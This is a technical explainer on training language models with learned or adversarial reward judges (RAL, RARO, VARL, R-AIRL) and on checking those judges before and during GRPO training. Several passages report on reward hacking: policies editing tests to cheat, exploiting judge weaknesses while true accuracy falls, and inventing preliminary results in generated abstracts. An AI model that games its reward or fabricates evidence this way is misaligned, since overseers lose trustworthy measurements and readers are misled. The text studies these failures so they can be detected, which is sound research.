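The correct answer's score falls, but the average reward rises, so the policy always gains by being right more often. In the last row, neither source produces wrong answers, so the formula gives 0/0 for a wrong answer's score. By the end of training, the judge may therefore be unreliable at scoring mistakes the policy used to make, which matters if the team wants to keep it for ranking answers.

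The method's main weakness is that a correct answer scores 0 if the references never use its form. If they always give the pressure in bar, the correct answer of 109 kPa gets the same score as the wrong answer of 2.00 bar. A real judge may be more lenient if it has learned from other problems that the two units are equivalent, but the loss doesn't reward it for that. The method also copies mistakes in the references, such as the misprint of 1.90 bar.

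The same formula rewards variety when the references vary. Suppose 70% of the engineers' mass balances use moles and 30% use masses, while the policy always uses moles. Its answers score 0.7/1.7 = 0.41, but its first few solutions that use masses would score close to 1. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the engineers' 70/30 mix, where every answer scores 0.5.

### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

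*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) tested whether such a judge could supply the whole reward. In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the judge is a language model that reads a problem and a final answer. It then outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and the probability of A is the reward. Like a judge that gives a Yes/No verdict without a rationale, this judge is equivalent to a value head that starts with useful weights.

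The judge's input excludes the policy's reasoning, and the ground-truth solutions contain no reasoning. The policy has to learn to reason through GRPO, with rewards based on its final answers.

Three of the tasks have exact answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to reward the policy. In the first, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, it writes an arithmetic expression that uses each of three or four given numbers once and reaches a target. In the third, it converts SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a chemical formula. For example, CCO stands for ethanol, whose formula is C₂H₆O, so the policy has to work out the hydrogens the notation omits. The policies had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family.

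The next table compares RAL with a verifiable reward (a checker's verdict), with the product of the two rewards, and with fine-tuning on the reference answers. The judge's size is in brackets:

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on references | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Verifiable reward | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Judge × verifiable reward | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
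| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1 (0.6B) | 71.8 (1.7B) | 77.3 (8B) |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 (4B) | 87.8 (32B) | 81.6 (32B) |

The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards out of 100, and a readable but wrong answer earns 20. If every answer was readable, 87.8 means the policy solved about 85% of the problems, and 44.9 means it solved about 31%.

With the larger judge, RAL matched the verifiable reward on the first two tasks, where its small leads are within the margins of error, and beat it by almost 14 points on the third. One likely reason for the larger lead is that when all eight attempts at a problem fail, the judge can still score some wrong formulas above others, which the checker can't. A checker that gave partial credit for nearly correct formulas might have closed much of this gap.

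The comparison also favours RAL because Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the baselines, to give the judge time to learn. They report each run's best result on the evaluation set. RAL can evidently perform as well as training with a verifiable reward, but the results don't show that it does so as efficiently.

Fine-tuning on the references beat every other method on the chemistry task but almost completely failed at multiplication, where the model had to write the product without working through any intermediate steps. Fine-tuning is much simpler than adversarial training, so the engineering team should try it first on short conversions and lookups.

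The multiplication results are surprising because the judge, like the policy, has no room to write out intermediate steps, yet even a 0.6-billion-parameter judge brought the policy to 86%. Judging is easier than multiplying because rough checks reject many wrong answers. For example, 4,327 × 6,518 must end in 6 and be about 28 million. The judge may also have memorised some products, since 3,000 training steps with 128 problems each amount to about 19 passes through the 20,000 training problems. That would not undermine the policy's accuracy on new problems, but a judge that relied on memory would be little use for ranking answers to them.

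For multiplication and Countdown-Code, the judge had information about what makes an answer correct from its prompt as well as from the reference answers. The multiplication prompt describes class A as the exact product, and the Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules for a valid solution. The chemistry prompt contains no such description, which makes the chemistry result more convincing.

### The effect of judge size

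In Countdown-Code, the smaller judges levelled off or got worse during training. The 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifiable reward, and the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook it after 4,000 steps. That judge is about 19 times the size of the policy it trained. In multiplication, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were enough.

Larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the policy's error more closely. A nearly correct product tended to score higher than one that was far off, even though the labels recorded only whether each answer came from the ground truth or the policy.

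As the policy learned to multiply, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, as the formula predicts. In Countdown-Code it stayed above 50%, perhaps because many puzzles have several solutions. With the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, both 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) and 48/(19 − 11 − 6) equal 24. If the reference solutions mostly use one form, the judge can identify a correct answer in the other form as the policy's.

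### Abstracts with no right answer

Bou and colleagues then tried two tasks without a checker. In the first, they asked an 8-billion-parameter policy for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, though all 5,000 references were biomedical. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that kept training, nearly all of the policy's abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first but recovered.

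For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the policy with a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They showed Haiku each generated abstract next to a real one and also told it that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which the evaluation did not count as biomedical. A judge that kept training would have learned that such abstracts almost always came from the policy. The two judges also differed in their model, format and type of reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of continued training. Freezing a trained copy of the 14-billion-parameter judge would have been a fairer test.

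The second task was to write the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health grant proposal from its title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Evaluators saw a real abstract and a generated one for the same title and tried to identify the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, as a percentage, where 50 would mean guessing:

| Writer of the abstract | Five language models as evaluators | Biomedical experts |
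|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | at most 4 | 44 |
| Policy fine-tuned on references | 4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 21 |
| Policy trained with RAL | 35 | 55 |

RAL clearly made the abstracts harder for language models to identify. The evidence from experts is weaker, because the gain over the untrained policy is 11 points and the margin of error on the final figure is 9.

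More importantly, an abstract can pass this test without being true. One generated abstract reports preliminary studies in which a new treatment reduced kidney injury in mice, but the policy had only the title and invented those studies. Real abstracts often describe preliminary results, so the training rewards the policy for inventing them. Similarly, a policy trained on engineers' explanations could learn to cite a pressure reading that nobody took. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge. The engineering team could put the column's operating data in both prompts, so that the judge might notice an invented reading.

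### Keeping the two models in balance

Training can stall if the judge improves too quickly. When it identifies every policy answer with near certainty, all the rewards are close to zero and the differences between them carry little information. RAL therefore skips the judge's update when its recent accuracy is above a threshold (90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks). After at most 20 or 50 skipped updates, RAL updates the judge anyway so that it doesn't fall too far behind the policy.

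The reward is the probability $D$, which stays between 0 and 1. The logit, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, is unbounded, and Damani and colleagues warn that a few extreme values can destabilise training. RAL also uses a KL penalty. Answers in the wrong format get no reward, and the judge doesn't train on them because they might contain some of the policy's reasoning, which would make the judge's task too easy.

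For the grant abstracts, the researchers added two more safeguards. They drew a third of the judge's training examples from earlier rounds, to keep the policy from returning to an old exploit that the judge no longer detected. They also scored answers with a slowly changing average of the judge's weights. At each update, the average kept 99.5% of its old value and took 0.5% from the latest judge, so a change in the judge's weights took about 138 updates to be half absorbed into the average. The policy's results still rose and fell during training, so it is safer to save copies of the policy regularly than to assume that the last one is the best.

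### RARO: a judge that reasons about pairs

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that uses a judge that writes out its reasoning. The judge receives a reference answer and a policy answer to the same problem, without labels showing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. GRPO trains a single network as both policy and judge.

In the mathematics experiments, the judge received a reward of 1 for picking the reference, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer. Picking an answer therefore has a higher expected reward than declaring a tie only when that answer has more than a 55% chance of being the reference. The policy received 1 if the judge picked its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

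Allowing ties partly fixes the problem with correct answers in unusual forms. The judge can convert 109 kPa to 1.09 bar and declare a tie, which gives the policy 0.6 instead of 0. But if the references always use bar and the policy often uses kPa, the judge can get a higher reward by always picking the answer in bar, and a correct answer in kPa then gets 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, and on about 40,000 poems. The table shows accuracy on DeepMath for three model sizes, and how often GPT-5 preferred the largest model's poem to the original:

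| Training | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| DPO, references preferred | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Verifiable reward | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – |

DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Here every pair preferred the reference to the policy's answer, the shortcut that also causes problems when training a reward model. After DPO, the largest model scored 7 points lower in mathematics than before training. RARO used the same references and gained 13 points, but remained 7 to 10 points behind training with the verifiable reward across the three model sizes. The gap was smaller on arithmetic puzzles like those in Countdown-Code, where RARO scored 54.4% and training with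 the verifiable reward scored 57.7%.

The trained judge could also rank answers to new problems. Cai and colleagues generated 16 answers to each test problem and had the judge compare them in a knockout tournament, with four judgements per comparison. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% with a single answer to 68.4%. They didn't compare the tournament with majority voting, so the judge may account for only part of the gain.

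Because RARO used one network as both policy and judge, a training step took only 15 to 32% longer than with a verifiable reward, but RARO needed more steps. Training was stable in mathematics, but in poetry the scores of both the policy and the judge swung up and down.

### Adding a checker or reasoning traces

Damani and colleagues keep the checker and use the judge for qualities that it can't measure. In their method, VARL, the judge is a language model with a classification head, which is a value head whose output becomes a probability. The reward is

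$$\text{reward} = c \cdot D,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping changes to the code about as small as those of human programmers. Training with the checker alone taught the policy to rewrite the code from scratch. In a version of Countdown-Code where the policy could cheat by editing the test, VARL reduced the cheating rate to 1%, even though 10% of the reference solutions cheated. The rate stayed above 96% when the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the references and then trained it with the flawed checker, even with a KL penalty.

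VARL would suit the engineering team's 2,000 calculations, since the checker can verify the result while the judge encourages clear, professional explanations. But multiplying their scores doesn't protect correct answers in unusual forms. If the judge scores a correct answer in kPa near 0, the total reward is also near 0. The team should convert all results to standard units before the judge scores them.

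*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, which needs references that include the expert's full reasoning. Its judge is a token classifier, so it can score partial solutions. The researchers expected that a judge trained only to tell expert solutions from the policy's would learn differences in style, so they changed the labels. They label a policy solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and they add expert solutions with inserted errors as bad examples.

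The R-AIRL paper describes its method as free of external verifiers, but the method compares final answers, as a checker does. R-AIRL is therefore closer to retraining a reward model on labelled answers, except that the judge and policy train together. It couldn't label the team's explanations of flooding, which have no final answer to compare.

In tests with three policies and three datasets, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning on the expert solutions in seven of nine cases, counting its best version in each. A single score at the end of the solution usually worked best. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of problems with this version, 70.1% after fine-tuning and 38.4% when the judge scored every token. Scoring every token was more useful for finding errors. In solutions with one inserted mistake, the best judge's score fell most near the mistake 86.1% of the time, about 30 points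 above chance.

### Did the judge need to reason?

The four methods differ in the judge's form and in what it learns from:

| Method | Form of judge | Sees the reference while scoring | Supervision besides reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | One token | No | None, apart from hints in some prompts |
| RARO | Written reasoning, then a choice or tie | Yes, but unidentified | None |
| VARL | Classification head | No | Checker |
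| R-AIRL | Token classifier | No | Expert reasoning and agreement of final answers |

RAL's results show that written reasoning isn't always necessary. RARO's results seem to conflict with this, because removing the judge's reasoning lowered accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as fine-tuning on the references. Without reasoning, the judge declared a tie every time, and the policy stopped learning.

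The tie reward probably contributed to this collapse. A judge that can't identify the reference more than 55% of the time gets the most reward by always declaring a tie. RAL's judge can't declare a tie and learns directly from the right label, even when it starts out guessing. RARO's judge was also the same size as its policy, 1.5 billion parameters in this test, and a model that small has difficulty checking a mathematical answer in a single pass. RAL needed much larger judges on its harder tasks.

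Removing the pairs from RARO lowered accuracy to 36.9%, and removing the examples from earlier rounds lowered it to 35.4%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three parts matters most. It does suggest that a reasoning judge can also fail if the rest of the training is unstable.

None of the studies compares a large one-token judge with a smaller reasoning judge that uses the same amount of compute. The engineering team could start with the one-token judge, since it takes less compute to run and is simpler to train. If it can't tell reference solutions from the policy's answers even at the start, when the policy still makes many mistakes, a larger judge or written reasoning may help.

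### Does the judge learn only style?

The judge, like a reward model that always prefers the worked solution, can distinguish the engineers' solutions from the policy's answers by style alone. The policy could then earn high rewards by copying the engineers' style while its explanations remain wrong.

Some of the evidence supports this worry. When Damani and colleagues gave their judge whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. When they removed the checker from the bug-fixing task, the policy learned to make small changes, as a human programmer would, but didn't fix more bugs. Training with the judge alone also didn't meaningfully improve accuracy in their version of Countdown-Code.

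RAL's results on short answers are the best evidence against the objection. A product or a chemical formula leaves almost no room for style, so the policy could hardly have improved as much as it did unless the judge's scores reflected correctness. But these results don't show that a judge trained on long explanations, which can also differ in style, will get past style and learn to recognize correctness.

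Bou and colleagues argue that the judge will move beyond style, because a difference in style stops being useful once the policy has copied it. The formula for the best judge supports this in principle, but in practice the judge must also be able to detect the next difference. In the bug-fixing experiment, the policy learned to match the size of human changes, and improving correctness would then have required a judge that could tell whether a program worked. The researchers read a sample of the grant abstracts and found that the arguments became more coherent during training, but nobody measured whether the science was sound.

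RAL succeeded on Countdown-Code with a judge that received only the expression and a note on whether the policy had edited the test, while VARL's judge received both complete files. RAL also used newer models, a more informative prompt and, in its best runs, much larger judges. Any of these could explain why the two sets of results differ.

Removing stylistic cues from the judge's input is a sensible precaution. Damani and colleagues had a language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the judge only the summary. This made training more stable and raised the reward for quality. The engineering team could reduce each explanation of a flooded column to its proposed cause, supporting evidence and recommended action, in the same format whether an engineer or the policy wrote it. The judge could then no longer use sentence length or layout to tell them apart, though the summary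 might also omit a detail that made the explanation wrong.

For calculations, the equivalent is to give the judge only the final result in standard units. A checker can then do the same job more reliably, so adversarial training makes most sense for open-ended questions, where the evidence that it improves correctness is weakest.

The small amount of data is another obstacle. RAL used between 5,000 and 20,000 references per task, VARL used 15,000 to 25,000, and RARO used tens of thousands or more. With 2,000 references and 64 problems per step, 4,000 steps would mean 128 passes through the collection. The judge could memorise the engineers' explanations and reject all others, including good ones. The team would have to stop much earlier or collect more explanations. The explanations need no labels or matching final answers, so the team could use reports that engineers have already written.

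## Checking an adapted reward model before and during training

Whichever way the chemical engineering team adapts its reward model, it still has the 200 problems it kept out of training. The team can use their worked solutions to check the model's scores, first on stored answers and then on answers from a policy in training. The checks that take the least work come first, since a model that fails them isn't worth a training run.

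### Accuracy on held-out problems

Suppose the policy answers each of the 200 problems once, and the reward model classifies 180 of the answers correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} = 0.021.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about ±4 points. If the team used 100 of the 200 problems to choose a merging weight or a cutoff, only the other 100 give an unbiased figure, and the margin grows to ±6 points. Results by topic are much less precise, with a margin of about ±13 points for 20 heat-exchanger problems.

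Sampling 16 answers per problem gives 3,200 cases, for which the same formula gives a margin of ±1 point. That margin is too narrow because answers to the same problem aren't independent. A reward model that doesn't account for the gas law's need for absolute temperature will misjudge many answers to the vessel problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test.

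The simplest correction is to compute the share of answers judged correctly for each problem, then treat the 200 shares as the data. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.18, the standard error is $0.18/\sqrt{200} = 0.013$ and the margin is ±2.5 points. Extra answers to the same problems narrow the margin somewhat, but eventually only more problems help. Near-copies of a problem should count as one problem.

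### Acceptances when most answers are wrong

A test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers can make a judge look better than it will be in use. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds. For every 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Policy's success rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
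| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 97% |

When the policy solves only 5% of problems, about two in three accepted answers are wrong. Accepting 99% of correct answers instead of 90% would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct (the last column) only from 32% to 34%. Accepting 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it to 83%.

The team should therefore measure separately how often the reward model accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. These rates can differ widely. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a language model judging MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. On another test, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If 5% of the answers being judged were correct, about 12% of the answers the first judge accepted would be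 correct, compared with 62% for AceMath-7B-RM. The AceMath test used artificially corrupted wrong answers, which may be easier to reject than real ones.

A low share of correct acceptances ruins a filtered dataset, but GRPO can tolerate it better. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive that the direction of learning depends on

$$J = \text{share of correct answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}.$$

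The policy improves if $J$ is positive and gets worse if it is negative. The average difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers is $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For the judge in the table, $J$ is 0.8, and at a 5% success rate the difference is 2.3, half of the 4.6 that a perfect checker would give, so the policy still improves, but more slowly. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter policy, Python problems and artificially flipped rewards, training switched between improving the policy and making it worse around $J = 0$, as predicted.

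Real judges' errors are not purely random. In groups of eight answers, a policy with a 5% success rate produces no correct answer 66% of the time, and the judge accepts at least one wrong answer in 57% of those groups. The resulting updates mostly cancel out if the judge's errors are random, but they all push the policy towards the Celsius mistake if the judge always accepts it. $J$ can also be positive overall but negative on gas-law problems, so the team should calculate it for each topic.

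*Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that judges recognise correct answers less often on harder problems, partly because they compare them with their own wrong solutions. It finds no clear trend in how often they recognise wrong answers as difficulty rises. Taking more votes may not make judges more reliable. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), going from one judgement to nine on MATH-500 raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%.

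### What the scores depend on

The old mathematics model is the natural baseline, and both models should score the same answers. Suppose the new model gets 180 of 200 right and the old one gets 168. If these are treated as separate samples, the difference is 6 points with a margin of ±6.6, which could be chance. But suppose the new model alone is right on 18 answers, the old one alone is right on 6, and they agree on the rest. Using the difference on each answer, as Miller recommends, reduces the margin to ±4.7 points, so the improvement is probably real.

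The second control is a small classifier that uses only length and format, such as the number of words and equations and whether the final result is in a box. The team trains it on the same labels and measures how often it scores a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same problem. If the classifier does this for 75% of pairs and the reward model for 78%, the reward model may have learned little beyond length and format. The most useful pairs are those the classifier gets wrong. A reward model that ranks 80% of them correctly must be using something other than length and format, while one that ranks 30% correctly is probably relying on them. The team can test whether a judge uses the reference solution it is given by swapping in the solution to another problem, as in the ExpRL experiment.

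Best-of-N is a harder test because selecting the highest-scoring answer favors answers the reward model overrates. The team can sample 64 answers to each held-out problem, select the highest-scoring answer from sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and check each selection against the worked solution. Accuracy should keep rising with N and exceed that of majority voting at N = 64.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) selected programs with a weak judge that used only a program's length and short token sequences, much like the format classifier. A program's true reward was the share of tests it passed. With 2,048 candidates, selecting by running the programs gave an average true reward of 0.83. The true reward of the weak judge's selections rose until about 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10, barely above the 0.08 of a random program, while the judge's own score kept rising. In a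 larger set of programs, the true reward levelled off instead of falling. With language models as judges, the selections of a stronger one held up significantly better.

Best-of-N performance also needs to be measured directly because summary statistics can mislead. In the same study, some judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the true reward, yet when choosing among 32 candidates, these judges achieved 74% of what a perfect selector did. They picked the top answer well even though they graded the others poorly.

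### A short run between a floor and a ceiling

A reward model that passes these checks may still train a policy badly, so the next step is a short GRPO run. Improvement in this run is only weak evidence that the reward model works. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) cites work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics with incorrect rewards, and a later study that disputes how harmless such rewards are. To test whether the reward model is responsible for its own policy's improvement, the team can do two more runs that change only the reward. One gives each answer 0 or 1 at random, which provides a baseline. The other uses the checker and the known solutions, which provides an approximate upper bound.

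Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran this comparison in mathematics in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their own company, FuturixAI, built the judge, FxAI-DM, on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it for general decision-making, not on reward-model data. A trained readout head takes the last hidden state and returns a probability for each option named in the prompt, without generating text. It works like a value head that can answer different questions.

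To score an answer, the software asks whether the final result is correct, once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first. It averages the two probabilities to reduce any preference for a position. It then adjusts the average $p$ with

$$r = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right),$$

where $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The judge never sees the reference solution.

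According to the paper's summary, about a hundred labels are enough for this calibration, and offline tests support that. But the reward used in training was fitted on 1,024 labelled answers, all written by models other than the policy.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 MATH problems with eight answers each and no division by the standard deviation. The "ordinary output" row uses the same base model and calibration method but takes the probabilities from its normal output layer, as a generative model without a rationale does. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

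| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Base model, ordinary output | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Known answers | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 |

On MATH500, FxAI-DM achieved almost all of the improvement over the random reward that the known answers did. The confidence interval for its difference from the known answers runs from −1.8 to +1.5 points. The ordinary output layer achieved about two thirds of that improvement, but its 1.3-point deficit to FxAI-DM is also within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a calibrated judge that answers in one pass, but much weaker evidence for the special readout head. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so score differences on those sets mean little.

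With FxAI-DM as the reward, the policy's average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, which could have been a sign of reward hacking. In the ceiling run, which used the known answers instead, it grew to 1,049 tokens, so longer reasoning was probably just useful.

FxAI-DM did less well on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. They also gave partial credit for progress, measured as the expected share of steps before the first error. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the known answers. That gap is within the margin of error, but accuracy on the training problems was lower too. The judge's average estimate that the policy's answers to the training problems were correct was 28%, but only 17% were. The judge had been calibrated on a set of mixed difficulty,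 and that calibration didn't carry over to one where most answers were wrong.

Partial credit worked better alongside the known answers, scoring 75.7%. To check whether the judge located real errors, the researchers had the policy restart failed solutions from just before and just after the step the judge had flagged. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% before and 9.7% after. The engineering team could run the same test without labelling any steps.

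The judge was also overconfident about code. Only 74% of the programs with uncalibrated scores above 0.9 were correct. Refitting the two numbers $a$ and $b$ on 100 labelled programs reduced the average gap between score and accuracy from 14 points to 9. The engineering team could do the same with 100 answers to different engineering problems, including hard ones.

All these training results come from one run per reward, in mathematics, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train with an ordinary value head or a judge that reasons. The engineering team's results will also be less precise. With 200 test problems instead of 500, the margin on a difference between two runs would be nearly ±3 points, so the team can use a short run to detect a reward model that is no better than chance, but not to rank two good ones.

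### When the reward rises and accuracy doesn't

A reward model that passes every test before training can still become inaccurate during training. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers use a faulty shortcut that the reward model scores highly. This lowers the reward model's measured accuracy by at most one percentage point, so nobody notices. GRPO then makes the shortcut more common. Once 40% of the answers use it, the reward model is scoring answers quite unlike those it was trained and tested on. The average reward has risen, while the policy's true accuracy has stalled or fallen. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, since the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. The policy can exploit weaknesses in both generative and value-head reward models to earn high rewards for bad answers.

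Plesner and colleagues saw this pattern with a generative judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems, using a judge to predict which unit tests each program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true test score rose from 0.49 to 0.70 early in training, then fell to 0.65 while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.87 and stayed there, close to the 0.90 reached when the reward came from running the tests. They did only one training run with each judge.

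Random errors were far less harmful. Reversing the test results for all answers in a randomly chosen 20% of groups lowered the average score by less than one point, although the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three. A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will end, and whether the judge keeps making the same mistake matters more.

The gap between the reward and the true score can become large quickly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the reward reached 0.94 after 150 steps, while the true score on held-out problems fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward for the same number of steps raised the true score to 0.87.

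To catch this, the team can have the policy answer the held-out problems every 25 steps or so. The policy must not train on these problems. The reward model scores the answers without seeing the solutions, the checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the team plots average reward and accuracy. If the reward keeps rising over several checks while accuracy stays flat, the team should stop the run and return to an earlier copy of the policy.

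The two averages don't have to be equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for a judge's acceptance rate, from which the expected gap follows:

$$\text{acceptance rate} - \text{accuracy} = f - \theta\,(f + m),$$

where $\theta$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ is the share of wrong answers accepted and $m$ is the share of correct answers rejected. With both error rates at 10%, the gap is +9 points when the policy solves 5% of problems, 0 at 50% and −6 at 80%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the gap shrinks as the policy improves. A gap that widens while accuracy holds steady or rises means that the judge is making more mistakes in the policy's favour.

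If the error rates are known, you can also solve the formula for $\theta$, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for estimating accuracy from a judge's verdicts. This is risky during training because the error rates may be changing.

Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant for each problem, so the gap between the scores and accuracy is meaningless. Changes in the scores over time are still informative if the team uses the same problems at every check, because the constants stay the same. The team should also track how often the model scores a correct answer above a wrong one to the same problem.

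Open-ended questions have no checker to supply the second curve. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robotics, suggests scoring answers again with several judges that the policy never trained against. A policy that has only learned to score well with its own judge should score worse with the others. But judges often share weaknesses. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong mathematics answers, so an engineer should still read a sample of the answers.

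### Relabelling fresh answers

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the reward model on the policy's current answers. The team samples and labels new answers to its 1,800 training problems as before and adds them to the old data. It then repeats the held-out tests before resuming training, because the error rates measured on the old policy's answers no longer apply.

Reddy M and Karmakar compared a fixed reward model with one they kept refitting during GRPO, using true results for 10% of the data. With the fixed model, the true reward fell by 90% while the model's score climbed. With refitting, the final true reward was six times as high. Labels from a language model worked less well for the same budget. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise reports that using correctness labels on a sample of answers to correct the training updates reversed a fall in accuracy.

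The labels have to come from outside the reward model. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image models, repeatedly updated a judge on its own verdicts. Each update improved the judge's agreement with outside judges only briefly, and the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. A judge that trains alongside the policy avoids this only if its labels are independent, for example if they record who wrote each answer.

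Relabelling creates a problem of its own, because an improved policy no longer makes its old mistakes. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied judges that check one requirement of a correct answer. Suppose a judge detects Celsius errors perfectly, and the team tests how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. If a share $q$ of the wrong answers already use kelvin and fail for another reason, the judge ranks a correct answer above a wrong one with probability

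$$1 - \frac{q}{2},$$

counting ties as half. When the policy often uses Celsius and $q$ is 0.2, the judge scores 0.90. Once the policy has learned to use kelvin and $q$ is 0.96, the same judge scores 0.52, and the team might replace it although nothing is wrong with it.

Retraining on fresh answers alone can then harm the reward model, because those answers contain almost no Celsius errors to learn from. In an experiment on electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that such updates made the judge worse at catching the old errors in another model's answers. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this. The engineering team should therefore keep a fixed collection of the policy's early mistakes, add part of it to every round of retraining, and test the reward model separately on each kind of mistake, using examples it has not seen.
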